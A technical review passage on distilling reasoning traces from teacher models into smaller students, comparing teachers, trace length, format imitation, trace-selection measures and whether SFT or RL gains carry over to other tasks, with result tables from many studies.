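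To compare the traces, Li, Xi and colleagues used a language model to label each step. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in gpt-oss's. After R1 proposed an idea, its next step was another new idea 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The student model Qwen3-8B also jumped between ideas more often after training on R1's traces, and it sometimes returned to approaches it had already abandoned.

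Two experiments support the view that this branching does harm. Deleting a random 10% of steps from every gpt-oss trace clearly lowered students' scores, while doing the same to R1's traces had little effect and sometimes helped, which suggests that many of R1's steps were unnecessary. The researchers also ranked R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" or "alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% when trained on the half with the fewest such steps, 57.4% on the full set and 56.2% on the half with the most.

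Dropping the longest fifth of R1's traces lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 54.5%, so excessive length isn't the whole problem. However, the longest traces probably solve the hardest problems, so this filter may also have removed useful questions. Filtering traces by their count of branching words recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points separating the two teachers, so branching is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rest of the gap must come from branching that the word count missed or from other differences between the traces.

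Much less is known about the effect of checking, because neither experiment isolates it. Verification and backtracking together make up less than 5% of the labelled steps in R1's traces and less than 3% in those from gpt-oss. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted the thinking part, they removed the checks along with the exploration and most of the calculation.

Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, compared the same two teachers on 242,000 mathematics problems and found much smaller differences in accuracy. They trained two 12-billion-parameter base models, Mistral-Nemo, which came out before reasoning models existed, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, which had already been trained on some of R1's traces.

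| Student and test | Pass@8, gpt-oss / R1 traces (%) | Average tokens, gpt-oss / R1 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, MATH500 | 88.8 / 88.0 | 3,456 / 14,293 |
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2025 | 30.0 / 23.3 | 12,951 / 29,328 |
| Nemotron-Nano, MATH500 | 98.0 / 99.0 | 1,350 / 5,931 |
| Nemotron-Nano, AIME 2025 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 7,980 / 20,179 |

These results are compatible with those of Li, Xi and colleagues, who measured average accuracy per attempt, because pass@8 can hide a difference in reliability. The difference in length is much clearer. R1's traces averaged about 15,500 tokens and those from gpt-oss about 3,500, and the students' responses on MATH500 differed by a similar factor. On AIME, the average response from the Mistral-Nemo student trained on R1's traces was so close to the 32,768-token limit that many attempts were probably cut off.

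The Nemotron student's loss on R1's traces was low from the start, which Shmidman and colleagues attribute to its earlier exposure to such traces. Earlier exposure can't explain the low loss that Li, Xi and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B, because Meta released that model before R1 existed.

### Length

Long traces take more compute to train on and lead the student to write long answers, so developers want to shorten them. But replacing them with ordinary short solutions can make the student less accurate. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained their student on short solutions from another dataset, its MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, and it did worse on the other three benchmarks too. Those solutions also differed from the long traces in ways other than length, so length alone may not explain the drop.

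In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) instead had other models rewrite each trace in fewer words. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120b, mostly on multiple-choice questions in medicine and algebra. Two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Ministral-3-14B, each rewrote all the traces, shortening them to between 9% and 21% of their original length on average. The table gives, in order, students' overall accuracy after training all their parameters on the original traces, the Llama rewrites or the Ministral rewrites.

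| Student | Qwen3.5 as teacher (%) | gpt-oss as teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 / 48.1 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 51.9 / 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 / 66.5 / 65.2 | 75.4 / 66.9 / 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 / 83.4 / 81.7 | 86.6 / 83.0 / 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 / 76.9 / 75.4 | 84.4 / 77.6 / 76.7 |

The original traces gave the highest accuracy in every case, including with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. But the rewritten traces needed only 12% to 30% as many training tokens and made students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. Griot and colleagues say the 9-billion-parameter student gave up 3 to 5 points of accuracy for about 5 to 10 times the accuracy per token. A developer whose model has to answer millions of routine questions might well accept that. However, each student went through its data only once, so those given rewritten traces trained on far fewer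 tokens, and further passes might have narrowed the accuracy gap.

Griot and colleagues also cut off the original Qwen3.5 traces at the length of the Ministral rewrites. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse when trained on the cut traces than on the rewrites, as did the smallest student when trained with LoRA, but the two larger students did about equally well on both. The rewrites evidently keep useful steps from later in the trace that cutting removes. The cut traces gave a lower training loss than the rewrites in every case, so the loss was again a poor guide to the value of the data.

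Training on answers without reasoning took the least compute and gave the worst results. The best student trained this way scored 78.1%, compared with 86.2% for the same model when trained on the original traces. When the researchers trained all the parameters of the 0.8-billion-parameter student on answers alone, it scored 0.1% and almost always kept writing until it reached the token limit.

The comparison between teachers suggests that length itself doesn't help. The gpt-oss traces were about half as long as those from Qwen3.5, but students trained on the original gpt-oss traces did at least as well. Part of their advantage may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per response, which the smaller students reached more often after training on the longer Qwen3.5 traces. Even so, traces that the teacher wrote concisely seem to be better training data than traces that another model shortened.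 The shortening may have removed intermediate calculations that a small student needs.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* found a similar advantage for complete reasoning in coding and defensive computer security, according to a summary by O'Shei (2026), *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, and the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

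### Format imitation

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, argue that students mostly learn to imitate the format of a worked solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining, on ten short solutions for each benchmark, and its average score on five benchmarks rose by 26 points. Five repeat runs with different sets of ten solutions gave similar results on the four benchmarks they covered. Ten solutions can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so these gains suggest that it mainly learned the format.

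| Ten training examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with disrupted steps | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the answer | 46.7 |
| Answers only | 8.3 |

Adding more examples, up to 2,500 from each source, did not improve results further. The gain also depended heavily on the base model. On a slightly larger group of benchmarks, ten examples raised Llama-3.1-8B only from 3.6% to 11.2%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 9.9% to 10.2%. The examples seem mostly to have helped Qwen use mathematics it had already learned in pretraining.

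Li, Cao and colleagues used LoRA to update less than 5% of their student's parameters and got scores close to those from full training. Earlier research had found LoRA poor at teaching new knowledge, so they infer that the student mainly learns patterns of reasoning. They also found that one attempt by a trained student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before training, which is consistent with that inference.

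The argument is less convincing as an account of everything a student learns. Yang and colleagues use "format" for the whole step-by-step procedure, including the intermediate calculations. A student trained on answers without steps scored far below the untrained model, presumably because it stopped working problems out before answering. Disrupted steps and garbled text each removed nearly half of the gain, and reasoning that didn't match its answer removed about two-thirds, so a solution also has to make sense for the student to get the full benefit.

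The choice of student matters too. A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to finish properly or to put its answer where the checker can read it, and ten examples could fix that. Li, Cao and colleagues used a student that was already instruction-tuned and already wrote step-by-step answers. Training on long traces still raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 40.0%, while training on the tidy solutions alone lowered its average score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test formats with self-correction. Sun and colleagues' results on hard AIME problems show that the plateau at ten examples does not hold for long traces.

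*Format imitation* could also mean that students write long traces without learning when they need them. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) calls this a "Cargo Cult" effect, in which distilled students copy their teachers' wordiness but not the way teachers adjust their effort to the task. The students' effort correlated only weakly with the demands of the task (0.34 on average), and often more weakly than before distillation. But students can write more on harder problems. The one that Li, Cao and colleagues trained used about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH500 and 16,000 on the harder AIME, up from 684 and 825 before training.

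If students only imitate, small changes to a problem should lower their accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark of altered MATH problems, on which the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16%, but they did not test their own students on altered problems. The models they cite are commercial systems whose developers also used other kinds of training, so a drop in their scores can't be attributed to imitating a teacher. A better test would give a student the same altered problems before and after distillation, to check whether it still improves.

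## Matching the teacher's solutions to the student

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a stronger student. Guha and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter student learned more from QwQ-32B than from R1, the stronger model. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for seven of the teachers.

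| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
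| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |

The smallest teacher, with 4 billion parameters, came within a point of the best result for every student. R1 ranked third of the 11 teachers for the 14-billion-parameter student but seventh for the 3-billion-parameter one. Still, the teacher rankings for those two students have a correlation of about 0.69, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus came last for all five students. Some traces are evidently poor training data for any student, while the value of others depends on the student.

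A correct solution can be hard to learn from if it leaves out steps. Suppose the problem is to count the necklaces of four beads in two colours, treating rotations as the same. A strong teacher might write that Burnside's lemma gives $(16 + 2 + 4 + 2)/4 = 6$, while a weaker one lists the six necklaces. A small student can learn to write the strong teacher's solution, but on a new problem it also has to work out how many colourings each rotation leaves unchanged, which that solution doesn't show.

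### The small-model learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested how this depends on the student's size. They trained ten instruction-tuned students, six from the Qwen2.5 family and four from Llama 3, on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. An early version of QwQ-32B wrote the long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones, so the two teachers were the same size. They trained each student for two epochs and then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME.

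| Student | Long traces (%) | Short traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The smallest students did better with short traces, while the largest did much better with long ones. In the Qwen family, the crossover lies between 3 and 7 billion parameters. A second comparison used only short traces, from a teacher with either 72 billion or 3 billion parameters, and the small students tended to learn more from the smaller teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues call the pattern across both comparisons the small-model learnability gap.

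Their remedy is to mix one long trace with every four short ones. The 3-billion-parameter student trained on this mix averaged 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion worked about as well. Presumably the long traces supply examples of checking and exploration, while the short ones keep most of the practice at a level the student can manage. But the mix beat short traces alone by only 2.5 points, and a single AIME problem changes the five-benchmark average by two-thirds of a point.

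Size may partly be a proxy for knowledge. Li, Yue and colleagues found a smaller gap in students with extra mathematical training, and a larger gap in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. The difficulty of the problems also matters. *CoT-Valve* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K solutions of several lengths. The model's accuracy was 43.8% with the original solutions (116 tokens on average), 57.0% with solutions of about 280 tokens and 52.5% with about 500. Longer solutions caused no such drop in accuracy on harder datasets.

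### What happens with more data

A training set of 7,500 problems is small by current standards, so the gap could result from stopping early. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained nine instruction-tuned students on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's traces, one per problem, and averaged their scores on AIME, AMC (another American competition) and MATH500.

With 8,000 traces, students of all sizes got worse. Gemma-3-1B lost about three-quarters of its accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. Larger models needed less additional data to recover. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000, when the 1.5-billion-parameter student had just passed its own starting score. The smallest models were still below their starting scores after 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14% before training, and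 Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

Luo and colleagues explain the drop by suggesting that students learn to check their work before they learn to check it well. After training on 8,000 traces, the Qwen students reconsidered an earlier step in about 75% of their responses, up from under 5%. In the two students plotted, these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. In one test on plain arithmetic, a 3-billion-parameter student computed 11,250 + 50 as 11,290, rechecked its work several times, made the same mistake each time and marked the line "Correct". The same model trained on 64,000 traces got the sum right. The hopeful calculation about long traces given earlier is weakest here, because it assumed that a student corrects 95% of its mistakes.

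*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 long DeepSeek reasoning traces and attributed more than 60% of its wrong answers to repetition.

The size of the drop in *Through the Valley* may partly reflect the training settings, which changed along with the amount of data. The runs on 8,000 traces used batches of 8 and the runs on 128,000 used batches of 128, all at the same learning rate. Both made between 3,000 and 4,000 updates, but the updates in the small runs were noisier because each averaged over far fewer examples. Luo and colleagues chose the settings after a preliminary search, but they report no run that separates the effect of batch size from that of data size. They also did not train students on short solutions, so the experiment shows that small students recover from long traces, but it does not show that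 long traces eventually beat short ones.

It does suggest that training for two epochs was not the main problem for Li, Yue and colleagues. The students in *Through the Valley* went through their 8,000 traces four times and still got worse, so more passes over a small set seem to be a poor substitute for more traces. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student succeeded with 800,000 examples, which shows that long traces can work at that size, though a general model without its mathematical pretraining might not do as well.

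A student that training on traces has made worse may still be a better starting point for reinforcement learning (RL). Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen students further with RL on about 8,000 problems. Students first trained on 8,000 traces had lower accuracy throughout RL than the original models, but those first trained on 128,000 traces had much higher accuracy. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter student, which the 128,000 traces had made worse, ended 13% above the baseline.

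### Tokens the student would rarely write

One proposed cause of the gap is a small number of tokens to which the student assigns almost no probability. The SFT loss gradients are largest on these tokens, so even a few can account for much of each update.

It is less clear what these tokens contribute. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that many of them are self-talk, such as "hmm" and "wait", with little bearing on the argument. The paper proposes removing self-talk to make traces harder to distil, which suggests that it helps the student in some way. By contrast, *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) found that these tokens often occur where the reasoning could branch, and argues that a small model can't represent all the branches.

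Kim, Seo and Lee built a method on this idea, called Reverse Speculative Decoding. Ordinary speculative decoding speeds up a large model by letting a small one propose tokens for it to check. Here the roles are swapped:

1. The teacher samples a candidate for the next token.
2. If the student gives that token a probability of at least 1%, it goes into the trace. Otherwise the student samples a token of its own.
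3. Both models continue from the resulting text until the solution ends.
4. After up to 16 attempts at a problem, the developer keeps a trace with a correct answer. If there is none, the student trains on only the first 128 tokens of a failed trace.

The experiment used the 1,000 problems of the s1 dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the student. The average score covers two AIME exams, GPQA Diamond and MATH500.

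| Training data | Tokens below 1% (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.8 | 65.4 | 26.0 |
| R1's traces | 6.70 | 12.9 | 58.2 | 20.6 |
| The 7B teacher's traces | 2.98 | 12.3 | 58.8 | 20.3 |
| The student's own traces | 0.00 | 22.0 | 67.8 | 25.8 |
| Student proposes, teacher approves | 0.72 | 4.2 | 65.4 | 20.9 |
| Reverse Speculative Decoding, 1% threshold | 0.09 | 26.8 | 66.2 | 27.2 |
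| Reverse Speculative Decoding, 0.3% threshold | 2.02 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 24.5 |

At the 1% threshold, the student replaced only about one token in 156, and the logical steps in the traces remained similar to R1's. Familiar text alone was not enough, since training on the student's own correct solutions brought no gain, even with 203 attempts per problem to match the new method's compute.

The harm from ordinary traces is clearer than the benefit of tailored ones. The gain from tailored traces is 1.3 points, and on MATH500 it is four problems. More than half of the drop with R1's traces comes from GPQA, where the student scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests many responses never reached an answer, so length may have contributed as much as improbable tokens. The student had also already been through Alibaba's own distillation, so it may have had less to gain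 from 1,000 more problems than an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

The traces worked only for the model that helped generate them. Those made with Qwen3-0.6B did not help larger Qwen3 models or small models from other families. Qwen3-1.7B improved clearly on traces made with its own probabilities, but Llama-3.2-1B, which writes much more tersely, barely improved on traces made with its own. Repeating the procedure three times on one student made that student substantially worse.

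A 2026 successor, Interleaved-Policy Distillation, keeps the central step, in which the student replaces the teacher's least probable proposals and the teacher continues from the revised text. According to the abstract reproduced in *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's average over seven benchmarks from 24.55% to 29.72% on the s1 problems. Neither discarding unsuitable traces nor leaving improbable tokens out of the loss matched this result. Tokens left out of the loss stay in the context, so the student still has to learn to continue from text it would rarely write.

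Two other methods from September 2026 share the initials IPD. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) draws each token from a blend of the student's and teacher's probabilities, $(1-\lambda)p_\theta + \lambda q$, much as Gu and colleagues did in 2023. Calling the teacher at every token would take a lot of compute, so in practice the two models write alternating segments. The paper reports better results than SFT, on-policy distillation or one followed by the other. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026), the student writes until it proposes a token outside the teacher's top few choices. The teacher then writes until one of its tokens is among the student's top choices.

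Kim, Seo and Lee's claim that improbable tokens exceed what a small model can represent is probably too strong for models of around 8 billion parameters. In the comparison by Yang, Lai and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.2% after training on traces from gpt-oss-120b and 28.1% after training on R1's. Li, Xi and colleagues trained the same model on about 500,000 problems instead of 5,000, and found that gpt-oss's traces gave far better results than R1's. In both projects, students found gpt-oss's text harder to predict, at least at first. The projects also used different benchmarks and filtered the traces differently, but the simplest explanation is that students need more examples to learn from unfamiliar traces. It is doubtful that more examples would be enough for models of half a billion parameters, given the models that never recovered in *Through the Valley*.

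### Predicting which traces will suit a student

The obvious way to measure how well a trace matches a student before training is to compute the student's average loss on the trace, also called its surprisal. Yang, Lai and colleagues found that neither very low nor very high surprisal works well. Of six sets of traces, the one with the lowest surprisal for Qwen2.5-7B (0.55 per token) came from Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and the student reached 47.6% after training on it. It reached 42.7% with the highest-surprisal set (1.36) and 52.0% with the best set, which came from Qwen3-8B and had a surprisal of 0.65.

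They propose dividing the rank of each token by its surprisal. A token's rank, $r_j$, is 1 if the student considers it the most likely next token, 2 if it comes second, and so on. Over a whole trace, the rank-surprisal ratio is

$$\mathrm{RSR}(y) = \frac{\sum_j \min(r_j, 100)}{-\sum_j \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})},$$

and lower is better. A token that the student ranks second with a probability of 8% has a ratio of $2/2.53 = 0.79$. One that it ranks sixtieth with a probability of 0.1% has a ratio of 8.7. A token it already predicts with 95% probability scores worst of all, at 19.5, because there is almost nothing to learn from it. The measure therefore favours text the student would not usually write but finds plausible.

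Across the 11 teachers, the ratio's correlation with students' final scores averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal, 0.23 for the teacher's own test score and 0.01 for the teacher's size. Each correlation was calculated from only 11 datasets, and lowering the cap on ranks from 100 to 50 reduced the ratio's average correlation to 0.70, so the 0.86 may partly reflect tuning.

The better evidence comes from using the ratio to choose training data. For each of the 5,000 problems, Yang, Lai and colleagues selected the trace with the lowest ratio from 33 candidates, three from each teacher. Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.2% after training on these traces, compared with 45.7% for a random selection and 46.4% for the traces to which it assigned the highest probability. Four of the five students did slightly better with the selected traces than with those of the best single teacher. However,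 the method requires generating all 33 traces for each problem first.

Choosing a teacher takes less computation, since 200 traces from each candidate are enough. In a test with six candidates, the teacher ranked first by the ratio was good for every student, but it was always Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which also had the highest test score. Choosing by test score would have led to the same teacher, and the ratio showed an advantage only for the second-ranked teachers.

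*In Good GRACEs* (2025) predicts how useful a teacher will be from the student's gradients on a small sample of the teacher's solutions. In its own tests, this score had the strongest correlation with student accuracy of the four measures compared. In tests by Yang, Lai and colleagues, however, the correlation averaged 0.59, and the score chose teachers no better than picking the largest one. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the opening of each trace and recommends the teacher whose first tokens give the student the lowest loss. Combined with a way to pick difficult and varied problems, this let training on 5,000 examples match training on the 89,000 in an OpenThoughts mathematics set. The result is for the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the choice of teacher contributed.

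Another approach tailors the teacher's corrections to the student's mistakes. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) sample several of the student's attempts at each problem and record how often it fails and how often its wrong answers agree. If it fails in 8 of 10 attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 7 of those 8, they class the error as stubborn and ask the teacher for corrections that address that misconception. If the wrong answers are scattered, they ask for a complete, structured method. Among the corrections that reach the right answer, they keep the one whose first eight sentences after the student's mistake have the highest average log-probability under the student.

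They score only those sentences because later ones follow from an already corrected context and are easy to predict whichever correction the teacher wrote. The method had the best average over five benchmarks for both students they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Choosing the most probable text seems to contradict Yang, Lai and colleagues, but here every candidate corrects an error the student made, so the student can learn from even the most probable one.

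### Weaker teachers at equal cost

Before long traces became common, there was already a case for using weak teachers because they need less computation. Generating a token takes computation roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, so a 9-billion-parameter teacher can write three solutions with the computation a 27-billion-parameter teacher needs for one. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's Gemma 2 models of these sizes. With equal computation, the smaller model solved more of the training problems at least once and gave more varied solutions, although more of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. Students trained on its solutions generally did better than those trained on the larger model's, even when the student was the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

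If the strong teacher solves a problem 50% of the time and the weak one 30% of the time, three weak attempts have a $1 - 0.7^3 = 66\%$ chance of producing at least one correct solution, compared with 50% for one strong attempt. If the strong teacher solves it 5% of the time and the weak one 0.5%, one strong attempt has a 5% chance and three weak attempts have only 1.5%. The weak teacher's advantage therefore disappears on the hardest problems, which long-trace datasets now favour. Parameter counts are also a poorer guide to the compute needed per solution when one teacher's traces are four times as long as another's, as R1's are compared with those from gpt-oss.

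*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studies teacher strength more generally. The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained many students to match teachers' probabilities on ordinary pretraining text and fitted a formula to the results. In this formula, the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. As the teacher improves, the student improves up to a point and then gets worse. The best teacher depends on the student's size and amount of training data. Distillation was worth the compute mainly when the teacher already existed or would serve several students. With enough data, ordinary training caught up.

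These laws predict loss on general text for students that see all the teacher's probabilities, so their numbers don't transfer to SFT on a few thousand sampled solutions. The turning point they describe fits R1's ranking among the teachers, which falls from third for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student to seventh for the 3-billion-parameter one. It fits less well with Llama-3.1-8B. That student had the lowest scores of the five, but R1 was its second-best teacher.

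## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Most of the scores so far come from students trained and tested on mathematics. Such a student can generalise to new problems of the same kind, such as those on next year's AIME, or to other subjects that need reasoning, such as programming or physics. It can also keep or improve general abilities like following instructions, which rarely call for long reasoning. Nearly all researchers accept that students can solve new mathematics problems, but they disagree about other subjects and general abilities, and about whether RL improves them more than SFT does.

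### The claim that SFT memorises

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always included the current rules. SFT and RL used equal computation and started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT.

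In the text version of the card game, RL raised success under the new rules from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

A score of 1.3% is better evidence that narrow SFT can make a model ignore its instructions than that the model has a poor sense of direction. A model that kept writing "north" when the prompt asked for "left" or "right" would score close to zero however well it understood the route. The RL runs also let the model revise its answer after an automatic checker had responded. With up to ten checks, RL improved the card-game score under the new rules by 5.99 points, but with only one check the gain was 0.48 points. RL failed completely when Chu and colleagues tried it on the base model without SFT first.

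Ren and colleagues point out that this experiment did not use long reasoning traces. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, came closer to ordinary reasoning distillation. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. For SFT, they used solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, keeping only those with correct answers. For RL, they rewarded correct answers using GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at each problem.

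| Test | Base model (%) | SFT on long traces (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

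SFT and RL did about equally well in mathematics, science and planning. But SFT lowered the scores for programming and general abilities, and RL raised them.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models. They calculated an index by dividing each model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. A positive index means that some of the improvement carried over. SFT on reasoning usually helped with other reasoning tasks. In the main comparison, eight of nine SFT models had a positive index for these tasks, but all nine had a negative index for general abilities. All five RL models had a positive index for other reasoning tasks, and four had a positive index for general abilities.

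The size of the index means much less than its sign, because dividing by a small gain in mathematics inflates the index. In the controlled experiment, a third student trained on short solutions had an index of −250 for general abilities, against −41 for the one trained on long traces. The student trained on short solutions still had a higher average score on those tasks (29.0% against 21.1%), and its index was worse only because it had improved less in mathematics.

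The methods probably differ because RL trains a model on its own text and so changes it less. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on short solutions. Huan and colleagues also asked the models to write a resignation email. In the RL model's response, 14 tokens ranked differently than in the base model. The model trained on long traces had 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", so it was writing the email in the style of a solution to a mathematics problem.

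### Dip and recovery

Ren and colleagues suspected that experiments like this one stop too early. They built a set of 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one long trace from Qwen3-32B that ended in a correct answer. They trained several base models on this set for eight epochs, or 640 updates of 256 examples each, and tested them throughout training on mathematics, other reasoning and general abilities. The table gives averages over three runs with Qwen3-14B-Base.

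| Updates | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) | Tokens per LiveCodeBench response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 21,400 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 16,600 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
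| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

After 20 of the 80 updates in the first epoch, the student had lost more than half of its programming score and almost half of its IFEval score. By the end of training, it was well above its starting level in programming and science, and slightly above it on IFEval. Someone who tested it after one epoch would have concluded that training on mathematics damages instruction following and does little for programming.

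Part of the dip comes from unfinished responses. After 20 updates, the average response to an IFEval prompt was 28,300 tokens long, close to the limit of 32,768, so many responses presumably never reached an answer. But length doesn't explain the whole dip, because programming responses were longest after 40 updates, when the score had already recovered. Ren and colleagues also counted phrases that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "try again". In wrong answers to GPQA questions, these fell from about 26 per 1,000 tokens after 40 updates to 10 at the end of training. The student seems to learn first to write long traces and only later to use them well, as Luo and colleagues proposed when they saw a similar dip. Luo and colleagues had varied the number of traces, whereas Ren and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied only the amount of training.

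The dip also appeared with a constant learning rate, with R1 as the teacher and with an 8-billion-parameter IBM Granite model. Doubling the training to 16 epochs did no harm as long as the learning rate decayed. Scores fell broadly, even in mathematics, only when the researchers also doubled the learning rate and kept it constant.

The recovery is less reliable for general abilities than for reasoning. Granite's LiveCodeBench score rose from 7.8% to 43.8%, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. InternLM2.5-20B, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gained 8 points on LiveCodeBench and lost 4 on IFEval. So the IFEval improvement in the table, which comes from one strong base model, is not a general rule. Qwen3-14B also became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

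### Which data carry over

To test whether the long traces were responsible, Ren and colleagues trained fresh copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on three other datasets of about the same size. The first had the same mathematics problems and final write-ups without the thinking, the second had long traces for the number game Countdown, and the third had long traces for programming problems. The table gives scores at the end of a single run.

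| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, write-ups only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Countdown, long traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Programming, long traces | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

On LiveCodeBench, training on the short write-ups added 2.8 points and training on the long traces added 17.6. Since the problems and final solutions were identical, the difference must come from the thinking part of the traces. The student may have learned to check and revise its work, or it may only have learned to spend more tokens before answering. Short write-ups give it no practice at either. The write-ups did better on IFEval, where long deliberation helps little.

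Training on programming traces helped with mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics traces did. It raised the AIME score from 14.7% to 60.3%, the largest gain across subjects in these experiments.

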